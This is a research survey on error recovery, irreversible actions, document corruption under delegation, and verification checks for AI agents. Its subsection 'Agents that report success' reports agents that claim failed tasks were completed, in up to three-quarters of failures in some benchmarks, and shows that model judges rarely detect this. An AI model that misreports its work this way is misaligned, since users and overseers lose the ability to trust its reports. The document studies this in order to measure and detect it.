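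The completion rate varied widely with the type of error. Averaged over five agents, it was 45% after a typing error, 43% after a click on the wrong element, 43% after an action that did nothing, 29% after a skipped step, and 23% after a wrong setting or value. The hardest errors to recover from were misunderstanding the goal (17%), working on the wrong file, slide or range of cells (13%), and failing to stop when the task was finished or impossible (11%). The last type had only 13 examples, so its rate is the least certain.

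Errors that are easier to recover from generally leave something visibly out of place, such as garbled text. But an edit to the wrong slide looks like an edit to the right one, so the agent can find the mistake only by comparing the slide with the request. VeriGUI's check targets actions that do nothing, which are among the easiest errors to recover from.

### What each kind of undo can restore

An agent can use a visual check to detect that something went wrong, but the check doesn't undo the unwanted change. The usual ways of undoing it differ in what they restore.

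| Method | What it restores | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Recorded versions of files | Files it doesn't track, other programs' data, some unfinished operations |
| Snapshot | Everything saved in the snapshot | Later changes, which it overwrites, and anything outside it |
| Full reset | The starting state | Progress since the start, or any state on a live website |
| Replay after a reset | An intermediate state, if the actions work the same way again | States that depended on timing or on content that has since changed |
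| Undo, Back, reopening a tab | Recent steps in one application | Changes already sent elsewhere, some unsaved text |

Even version control does not always undo an action correctly. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested common tools with small artificial files. After an ordinary Git commit, the standard undo command restored the branch, the files and the list of changes awaiting commit. When the commit completed a merge, the same command lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress. If a colleague had committed something after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking that the latest commit was still the agent's own prevented this.

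Restoring a file from a snapshot also erases any edits other people have made since the snapshot was taken. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, it erased a colleague's later edit every time. Merging three versions of the file (the one before the agent's change, the one after it, and the current one) removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the procedure changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

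*EvoUndo* (2026) found a similar pattern in changes to an agent's own harness. In 300 tasks, the system had to undo one change and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot never achieved this. Restoring only the values affected by the first change always worked when the later change was elsewhere, but worked in only 53% of cases when both changes affected the same part. The paper's own method, in which a model writes a recovery program for each change, did worse, with success rates of 81% and 44% respectively.

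A full reset is practical in a test environment that researchers control, but an online shop or a company's email system can't be reset to undo an agent's mistake. Replay requires a reset and then repeats every earlier action, so it gets slower as the task grows. It is also unreliable. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs on isolated virtual machines, and only about 64% of their samples came from runs that succeeded in all three replays.

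Restoring an agent's saved state can create new errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may write a slightly different request the second time. The receiving service then treats the request as new, so the agent may pay the same bill twice or re-grant a revoked permission. To prevent this, the harness has to record each completed outside action and its result, then return that result instead of sending the request again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey included any way to roll back.

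Agents can often undo navigation errors with the Back or Close button. In *PrecogUI* (2026), an agent used such buttons or a saved checkpoint to recover in 12–19% of long tasks, and it resumed successfully in 70–73% of those. Neither method undoes effects outside the application.

### Returning to an earlier state by hand

When no snapshot or undo button is available, the agent has to reverse its own steps, for example by closing a dialog and restoring a setting. Bang and colleagues released a test of this ability, RETRACE, in October 2026. They count a return as successful only if the same later actions produce the same outcomes from the restored state as from the original. Matching screenshots aren't enough, because a hidden configuration file may have changed while the screen stayed the same.

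Suppose a successful run passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ by the actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_T$. The agent goes astray after $s_k$, tries to return, and ends in some state $\hat{s}$. In practice, the test counts the return as successful if

$$\Phi\big(\hat{s};\, a_k, a_{k+1}, \dots, a_T\big) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{screen}(\hat{s}) \approx \text{screen}(s_k),$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the task's own grader accepts the result of replaying the remaining actions. The test has four stages:

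1. An agent completes a task, and the researchers keep the run only if it succeeds in three replays.
2. They replay it up to an intermediate state, then tell the same model to go off course, by one step in most tests and by five in the longer ones. They keep the case only if the grader rejects the resulting state.
3. The agent gets a limited number of steps to recover.
4. The harness replays the rest of the original run and grades the result.

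The two conditions often disagree. In such cases, human judges agreed with the combined test 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the screenshot alone and 39% for the replay alone.

The researchers compared agents that continued the task with agents that were told to return to the earlier state and shown a picture of it. They then added instructed recovery to full OSWorld tasks, where a separate language model decided when the agent had made an error and how far back it should go. The table gives the results for unprompted returns and for full tasks, along with the variation between two runs.

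| Model | Returned unprompted within 2 steps, % | Within 10 steps, % | Tasks solved without recovery, % | Tasks solved with recovery, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 6.4 | 70.3 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 5.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 5.3 | 38.8 ± 0.6 | 41.6 ± 4.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3 | 7.8 | 17.3 ± 1.6 | 15.7 ± 0.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 54.9 ± 4.4 | 51.6 ± 2.5 |

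Telling the agents to return to an earlier state raised the success rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tests. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents can recover from mistakes but seldom do. The improvement shows this, but the low unprompted rates probably understate how well agents correct themselves. An agent that typed a wrong number may type the right one and carry on. By the time the test ends, it has moved past the earlier state, so replaying the old actions fails even though the agent has fixed the mistake. This would also explain why three of the five models did worse with more steps.

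The gains on whole tasks are small compared with the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.5 points and Qwen3.5-9B gained 2.8, while UI-TARS lost 1.5 and EvoCUA lost 3.3. In a separate set of three runs, Qwen gained 4.9 points when the recovery prompt contained only the history before the error, and 0.8 to 1.7 points in the other versions. The evidence so far suggests that explicit returns help capable general models a little and may harm models that are bad at them.

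A failed return can do harm because the harness wrongly reports to the agent that the environment has been restored. In one run, a failed return left the mouse pointer over the right-align button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the screen while the agent tried to scroll through a font menu as if the menu were open. If a return succeeds with probability $p$, gains $g$ when it works and loses $l$ when it fails, it helps on average only when $pg > (1-p)l$. When instructed to return one step, UI-TARS succeeded about 27% of the time. At that rate, a successful return would have to gain more than about 2.7 times as much as a failed one loses.

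A reliable way to return to an earlier state would be more useful. Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed and used replay to return the agent to a point before its error. With one or two further attempts, it solved more of these tasks than when it started over. The advantage shrank with more attempts, since repeated fresh starts also succeed eventually.

### Actions that nobody can take back

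Waghmare and Sufi say that an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and permission to write it back, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. For example, people who read a public message still know what it said after the agent deletes it. Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes: those with no effect, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can compensate for at a known cost (such as a refund), those that need a person or an outside process to reverse, and those that are irreversible.

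In one documented case from their tests, closing a browser tab destroyed unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind that web pages use for formatted writing. The editor was empty when the page was opened again, and the browser's command for restoring a closed tab didn't recover the text in Chromium, Firefox or Safari. Text in plain text boxes came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The researchers staged these steps with invented text, so the case shows what the action does but not how often agents lose someone's work this way. An action's name isn't enough to classify it, since the same click was harmless in one editor and destroyed the text in another.

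They also tested a database tool that made each update permanent before it replied, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. The agent could restore the old value only if it had saved a copy first, and doing so was safe only if nobody had changed the value since.

TaskVM, the system in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), shows the user these limits in advance by labeling each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. It doesn't claim that returning to a checkpoint also undoes changes in other companies' applications. The user also marks facts that must stay the same. For instance, if an agent postpones a meeting by a day, a flight already booked should not move. A separate model then checks new screenshots for both the requested change and the protected facts, so an unwanted side effect counts as a failure even when the main task succeeded.

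The useful time to check an irreversible action is before taking it, and the simplest check is to ask the user. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would interrupt users, based on 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rule that required asking before every action the agent might not be able to undo exactly would have interrupted these runs 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an interruption. Saving a copy before suitable file changes would have removed just one interruption, because most of the actions affected something other than a private file.

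## Tasks where errors raise no signal

Asking the user before an action helps only if the agent can tell that the action is risky, and many harmful edits look routine. Suppose an agent reformats a recipe and changes 200 g of butter to 800 g. The file still opens and the layout is right. No program checks whether the amount of butter is correct, so the error goes unnoticed until somebody bakes the dish or compares the file with the original.

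A financial ledger has slightly more protection because bookkeeping software usually rejects an entry whose two sides don't match. But it doesn't catch the same wrong amount on both sides, a payment filed under the wrong category, or a missing entry. BOBA-Bench withheld existing tests, so coding mistakes went unnoticed, but for most documents nobody has written any tests.

### Twenty edits without a check

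*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage builds up in such work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, appeared in April 2026 and has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. Each environment contains a real document, 5 to 10 possible edits, and some related files that the edits don't need.

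Writing a correct answer for every edit would have taken experts in 52 fields. The researchers avoided this by using pairs of edits that cancel out. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one in date order. If $s$ is the original document, $M$ the model, and $x^{\rightarrow}$ and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the two instructions, then

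$$t = M(s;\, x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t;\, x^{\leftarrow}), \qquad \text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}).$$

A perfect model gets the original back and scores 100%. Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session in which the model receives only the current files and one instruction, then returns the edited files.

Each domain has its own program that breaks a document into parts and compares them with the original's. In a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g can lower the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients has no effect. A 20% drop in the score therefore doesn't mean that 20% of the words are wrong.

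The table shows seven of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions, % | After 10, % | After 20, % | Runs with a large drop, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55 |
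| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96 |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Early performance was a poor predictor of final performance. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two interactions but finished 16 points apart.

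In individual runs, a document usually came through several round trips almost unharmed and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Depending on the model, these large drops accounted for 81–97% of all the damage. Averaged across runs, the decay looks slow and steady.

The risk was also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large drop in 6.5% of first round trips. If that risk had stayed constant, 49% of its runs would have had a large drop by the end, but only 38% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 77%, but the actual figure was 50%. Some combinations of document and edit must be much riskier than others. The edits also repeated within a run, and a model that had handled one well probably handled it well again. A user who finds the first few results perfect has therefore learned something about those edits, but much less about a different edit to the same file.

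In DELEGATE-52's extended runs, GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% after 20 interactions to 59% after 100. The decline slowed but did not level off, as it could have if the model had found and repaired old errors. If an error changes 200 g of butter to 800 g in a file, a model in a new session has no record of the original amount. It might find 800 g implausible, but to correct it, the model would have to contradict the only document it has.

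Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are probably harder for a user to spot than deletions, which can make a file noticeably shorter. Models damaged longer documents more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 60% on those of about 10,000.

These losses come from a stress test. Few people would order 20 major restructurings of a file without looking at it, and the edits had to be reversible, which rules out common requests such as summarising. But a model judge found that models carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six sampled steps. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may overstate how well the models did.

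The results are also becoming outdated. The GPT family's scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between models released 16 months apart, and several stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4. Today's best models presumably lose less, but that improvement alone wouldn't help anyone find the remaining errors.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the research team's May 2026 reply, emphasises that the benchmark measures whether content survives, not whether the user got what they wanted. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools. This is plausible given how much such checks help in programming, but the reply includes no measurements of those systems.

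### Why Python was the exception

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

In the main experiment, nothing ran the Python code. The models returned whole files and received no response, just as they did with recipes, so live feedback from compilers or tests can't explain Python's advantage.

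Feedback may still have helped during training. Developers can train models on programming tasks where running the program determines the reward. Laban and colleagues note that models do best in domains where such automatic rewards are possible. A model trained this way might make fewer errors in Python even when nobody runs the code. Training data also contains a great deal of Python, which would help with or without rewards.

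The experiment doesn't establish that training is the cause, because Python files differ from recipes in other ways. Models did better on repetitive, densely structured documents, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules, than on documents with a varied vocabulary, such as textile patterns. Code also repeats information. A function's name appears in its definition and wherever the program uses it, so a model that garbles one copy can restore it from another. A recipe may state the amount of butter only once. The Python scoring program might also overlook differences that matter.

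Researchers could isolate the effect of training by comparing how two versions of a model edit the same files, where the versions differ only in whether they trained on executable tasks. Until somebody does this, training is a reasonable but unestablished explanation. Either way, a coding agent can be reliable because it runs checks that catch errors or because it avoids errors in the first place, and DELEGATE-52 shows that the second effect can be large on its own.

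### Tools that return no verdict

The researchers then gave four GPT models a simple harness for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse. GPT-5.4 finished at 68.3% instead of 71.5%, and GPT-4.1 at 40.4% instead of 49.5%. The average loss was about 6 points.

Part of the explanation is overhead, since the models made about 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and had to process two to five times as much input text. The edits also required judgement that a short script can't provide, such as deciding which category an expense belongs to. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. For the rest, the models mostly wrote out files by hand, as before.

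A more basic reason not to expect much from these tools is that they let the model act, but none of them tested whether the edit was right. A script that puts a payment under the wrong category still finishes normally. An agent could compare the totals before and after the split, but it would first have to decide what must stay the same and then build the check itself.

Microsoft cautions that this harness doesn't represent systems built for a specific business task, and four models from one company are a narrow sample. Still, a separate benchmark, *DocOps* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Its agents edited documents, slides and spreadsheets, and often made edits that looked plausible in isolation. The most common failure was not adequately checking whether the content met the task's requirements. Other runs damaged the file's structure, such as its formulas or validation rules. If an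 agent replaces a spreadsheet formula with its current value, the cell shows the right number until somebody changes an input.

### Agents that report success

When the environment returns no error, the user often has only the agent's final message to go on. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measures how often that message is wrong. Most of the data are 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The benchmark grades the final state of the environment, so the grade doesn't depend on what the agent told the customer.

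Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while phrases such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as unclear. A human reader agreed with the resulting labels in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, % of failures | Honest failure, % | Unclear, % |
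|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

The share of success claims that are false is a more useful number for a customer. In the airline and retail domains, that share was between 11% and 12% if every successful run ended with a claim of success, and higher if some did not.

The phrase matching doesn't check whether the particular statement in the message is true. If an agent issued a refund that the shop's rules forbid and truthfully reported it, the run would count as a false success. The label is therefore better evidence that agents present failed tasks as finished than that they describe events that never happened.

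False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Its reasoning typically explained why the action should have worked but didn't check whether it had.

Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps for email, payments, shopping and music. At the end, the agent records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one has to interpret its wording. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". The models were old (GPT-4o was among the best), and the figure covers only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail". Two others recorded "success" whenever they finished.

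The rate was lowest for the Amazon app (65%) and highest for the Spotify app (95%). Advani suggests that a failed purchase is harder to hide than a failed change to a music library. In a typical AppWorld false success, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing, and then declared the task complete. Successful reads produce no error, so an agent that mistakes reading data for making the change gets no signal that anything is missing.

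### What the 3% in telecom can and can't show

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to trust what it reports. In the telecom tasks, which include fixing a phone, the simulated customer can also act and see the result. If the phone still has no connection, the customer can say so before the agent closes the case. This outside check may explain why false successes fall from nearly half of failures to 3% in the telecom tasks, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it.

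Advani rightly presents this as a hypothesis. Only one domain is of this kind, it had just 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more than the customer's role. Troubleshooting a phone is different work from issuing a refund, and telecom agents succeeded more often (89% of runs, against 78% in the other two domains). Failures in the telecom tasks may simply be obvious to the agent.

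The method could also have exaggerated the gap. Many of the phrases it counted as claims of success concern refunds, orders and reservations, so it might miss a telecom agent that wrote "your data is working again". But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if every unclear telecom failure were a false success, the share would rise only to 21%.

A direct test would run the same telecom tasks with and without a customer who can check the phone. *Callability Is Not Operability* came closer to this with matched runs, in which checking the end state reduced incorrect final claims for most models. It is therefore plausible that the customer's ability to check the phone caused the telecom result, but the evidence for this comes mainly from outside the telecom tasks.

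### Judges and detectors

If the environment raises no signal, a company might have another model read each run and flag suspicious ones. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several kinds of instructions. Advani measured AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

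The best judge scored 0.64, and it did no better (0.63) when it also received the full task description, including the list of expected actions. Confident language seems to have misled the judges. They rated runs that ended in a claim of success as more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its best score when Advani removed the agent's last message.

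In AppWorld, no judge scored above 0.54, but that is weak evidence that they judged poorly. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

Simple statistical detectors did better than the judges. They learned from labelled runs which words and phrases tend to accompany false success, and scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that weren't in their training data. When one detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

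The last comparison isn't fair because false successes were much more common in the judge's test runs than in the detector's. The reported rates imply about 45% for the judge and 7% for the detector. At a 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. The detector's higher AUROC shows that it did perform better, but its lead is much smaller than 72 to 13.

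The detectors also need labelled examples, and in this study the labels depended on the benchmark's grading of the final state. Someone therefore needs a reliable way to check a sample of the work before a detector can monitor the rest. Detectors trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest detector's score to between 0.79 and 0.83.

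Newer judges may do better than these old ones, though the much newer reviewers in BOBA-Bench did little better than guessing. Models also misjudge documents when they have the original to compare with. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 rated how closely edited documents matched their originals. Its ratings correlated at 0.63 with those of the scoring programs, and at 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly, apparently because they looked right. Flaws in the scoring programs may explain some of the disagreement, but a model that overlooks 800 g of butter when it has the original recipe is unlikely to notice the error without the original.

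### Signals that never reach the agent

Sometimes the environment reports an error, but the report doesn't reach the agent that has to act on it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. In one arrangement, a single agent opened the pages and wrote the answer. In the others, an orchestrating agent was allowed or required to delegate this work to a second agent, and saw only the second agent's final reply.

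Websites often refuse access, which produces an explicit error. When this happened, the single agent still answered about 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for the orchestrating agent when it had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. An agent that sees which source failed can look for another, but an orchestrator that receives only a fluent summary may have no sign that anything is missing.

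Refusals were also more common under delegation (17–20% of page visits, against 13%), so the affected questions differed between arrangements and may have been harder. The paper says only that the hidden errors may have contributed. If they did, an error can go unnoticed just because one agent summarises its work for another.

### Mathematics as a counter-case

Work can be good even without an automatic check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had made progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% have a complete certificate from the proof checker Lean.

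More than half of the work therefore lacked that check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it.

Lean would have rejected a complete formal version of the faulty argument, so either the argument had no complete certificate or the certificate proved a different statement from the one in the manuscript. The second possibility could apply to the whole release. Leech and colleagues point out that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Like a correct proof that the shop gives a discount on three order lines, a certificate for the wrong statement is valid but doesn't establish what was intended.

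Another 14 papers needed repairs within those four days. Together with the withdrawn papers, they make up about 2% of the manuscripts. That figure isn't an error rate, because experts need far longer than four days to read hundreds of research papers, and repairs are normal in mathematics at this level. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a procedure for revising the papers, so the company evidently expected more corrections.

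Even so, the release is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can do reliable work only if something corrects them along the way. Two features of the case limit how well it applies to ledgers and recipes.

One difference is that DELEGATE-52 counted every attempt, while OpenAI's release leaves out roughly nine in ten of the model's attempts at about 4,000 problems. The model's own judgement, Lean or a person must have separated the promising proofs from the rest. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much checking took place.

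A proof also contains the evidence needed to judge it. Each line has to follow from earlier ones, so a careful reader can find a wrong sign from the manuscript alone, whereas a mistaken 800 g of butter in a recipe contradicts nothing else on the page. This makes it possible to detect mathematical errors late, even when no signal appeared at the time, but other work may already depend on them by then. Two more papers already relied on the faulty argument when OpenAI withdrew it.

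## Building checks for tasks that lack them

Unlike a proof, most business documents don't contain the evidence needed to judge them, so someone has to build a check from something else, such as the saved file, the cited sources or a list of criteria. Suppose a maker of car chargers is deciding whether to enter a new country, and asks an agent for a market report with cited figures. The report has eight errors:

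- The saved file lacks the agent's last revision.
- Sales in the three regions are $40, $35 and $20 million, but the stated total is $100 million.
- The report gives growth from $80 to $100 million as 20%, when it is 25%.
- A market share doesn't appear on the page cited for it.
- The euro figures use an exchange rate that the agent never looked up.
- A competitor's loss comes from old accounts, although newer ones exist.
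- A whole page covers home chargers, which the company doesn't sell, and nothing mentions the two-year wait for a grid connection.
- The sales forecast will turn out to be far too high.

None of these produces an error message. The table lists the main substitutes for a test suite and what each could do here.

| Check | What it can expose in the report | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
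| Reading the file back | The missing revision | Mistakes the agent meant to save | A written condition for each action |
| Totals that must agree | The regional sales | Wrong numbers that still add up | Knowing which rules apply |
| Recomputing or looking up each claim | The growth rate, the market share | True claims that don't matter | Writing claims in a checkable form |
| Formal language | The missing exchange rate | Errors in the translation | The translation |
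| Model judge with written criteria | The old accounts | Whatever the criteria leave out | Extra model runs, tuning the judge |
| Human review | The home chargers, the grid connection | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Expert time |
| Later results | The forecast | Anything in time to correct this report | Months of waiting |

### Reading the result back

A normal reply from a tool doesn't prove that a change took effect. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) gives the example of a click that triggers a save in a web application but returns normally before anything has been saved. To check, the agent has to reread the file or record and compare it with what it should contain.

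Agents often don't check what they have written. In one task from *Soteria* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had to save the best result from a set of experiments. It made one call to list the experiments and another to write the file, but never opened the file to check it. It broke at least one of the study's rules in 21 of 43 tasks, most often by writing without checking. Soteria's system enforces the rules during the run, and its agent broke none. However, an agent can follow such a rule by opening the file and still miss errors in it.

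Reading back matters most when the reply is ambiguous. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that retries without checking may pay twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated tools that timed out, saved only part of a change or returned outdated information. After an ambiguous reply, their program waits, then checks whether the change has happened. It retries only if the change is missing, and it labels the request so the receiving system can ignore a duplicate.

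One task was to create and activate a customer record and send one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, an agent without the check completed 64% of 25 runs and repeated an action in 72%. An agent with the check completed all 25 and repeated an action in 20%. The researchers had told the first agent to retry without looking at the state, so the comparison overstates the check's benefit. In a separate test, checking without ever retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying (about 80% and 72% success), which suggests most of the benefit came from the check.

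The main difficulty is that someone has to define success for every action. A check that only looks for an invoice record will pass a record with no amount in it, and a check that runs too early can read the old state and cause a false alarm. Conditions that are too narrow also reject correct work. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two reviewers examined runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified. One found 37 correct results that the benchmark's scripts had rejected, and the other found 35. One script accepted several names for a picture of Mount Hua, but not "Mount Huashan.jpg". Neither reviewer found a wrong result that the scripts had accepted.

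A check can also damage the work. Luo and colleagues advise using a copy for any check that might change something, and then inspecting the final version again.

### Retrying a failed call or re-judging the result

An agent that has read its work back still needs a verdict on it. In June 2026, Rao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What to Format and How*, tested two sources of that verdict on Word documents. A typical request was to put all section titles in bold. Once the agent had picked the paragraphs, each change went through a loop:

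1. The model calls a formatting tool.
2. If the call fails with an error message, the model corrects the call and retries.
3. If the call works, the harness reads the new formatting from the document, and the model judges whether it satisfies the instruction.
4. If the model is dissatisfied, it rewrites the instruction and tries again, within a limit of three rounds.

The researchers compared formatting accuracy with and without this loop and grouped the documents by what triggered it. The table gives the change in percentage points.

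| Model | Only a tool call failed | Only the model's own judgement was negative | Both | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +6.1 | −0.9 | +2.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +0.1 | +5.0 | +2.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.7 |

Retrying failed calls helped all four models, though only Qwen3-235B gained more than a point overall. Re-judging finished work changed almost nothing, and the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Rao and colleagues suggest that the models have too little knowledge of formatting to assess it, so they flag correct work as violations and change it.

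The models had new information when they re-judged their work, because the harness had read the actual formatting from the document. But a list of fonts and sizes doesn't show whether the edit was correct, whereas an error message shows that something failed. A program could often check correctness by comparing the font size in the document with the requested 12 points. It would still miss a common error, which is formatting the wrong paragraph. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the agent found the right paragraphs, and if it puts the wrong one in bold, reading that paragraph back only confirms that it is bold.

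### Totals that must agree

An invariant is a relationship that holds whenever the work is right. For example, an invoice total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists similar rules for bank statements, payslips and loans. It also warns that a failed check doesn't prove the software misread the document, since the original may contain the mistake.

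*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reconciliation helps. Models received artificial bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts. They had to write the bookkeeping entries, cite the documents behind each one and compile a balance sheet. If the documents contradicted one another, the models were supposed to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

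The best of six models got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. For four of the models, a program that added up the model's own entries got the balance sheet exactly right 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the model did. As a check, this program then returned the differences between its balance sheet and the model's, for example that the model's current assets were $2,800 lower than the model's entries implied, and the model had one chance to revise. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families.

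The same feedback made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at recognising contradictory documents, perhaps because a request to fix the totals implies that a correct balance sheet exists. Reconciliation also can't detect a wrong citation. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote an entry with the right account and amount, it cited the wrong documents 52% of the time, and stronger instructions about citations lowered this by only 1.4 points.

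Having a program apply the rules is safer than having a model apply them. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) gave models the financial statements of 43 large American companies, sometimes with one number altered, and a checklist of relationships to examine. In nine of 14 runs, the model reported errors in 95–100% of the unaltered statements. In one run, the model raised no false alarms and found every alteration, but it found only 79% of them when Panda rounded the figures realistically.

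A checking program also needs the right rules. For instance, net income doesn't equal the change in a company's retained earnings if the company has paid a dividend. Whoever writes the program has to know such exceptions and decide how large a rounding difference to allow.

An agent can also check a conversion by reversing it, as DELEGATE-52 did with its pairs of edits. This exposes lost or altered content but not mistakes that cancel out. If the agent converts dollars to euros at the wrong rate and converts them back at the same rate, it gets the original figures.

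### Checking claims one at a time

No total in the market report depends on the growth rate, so only a check of that claim will expose the error. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, automated such checks for mathematics in November 2026. Their program tests each equation as soon as the model has written it:

1. The program scans the text for completed equations. It skips definitions, and also equations that state a condition to solve, such as $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$.
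2. A computer algebra system calculates both sides, using sample values for any variables.
3. If the two sides agree, or the system can't evaluate them in time, the model carries on undisturbed.
4. If they differ, the program deletes everything after the faulty line. It adds a sentence stating that the line is wrong and giving the two values, and the model continues from there. The program does this at most three times per question.

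The checking program never supplies the correct result and doesn't need a second model. Three open models attempted 2,700 problems five times with the checks and five times without. Each check took about 22–25 milliseconds of CPU time, and the models wrote 6–7% more text with the checks.

| Model | Correct without checks, % | Correct with checks, % | Answers interrupted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 53.1 |
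| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |

Depending on the model, the program found a violation in 22–72% of the answers that were wrong without checks. With checks, 21–51% of those answers were right. These repair rates probably overstate the benefit of the checks, because the two conditions were separate runs and some wrong answers would have been right on any second attempt. Accuracy among the flagged answers rose by only 6 to 10 percentage points.

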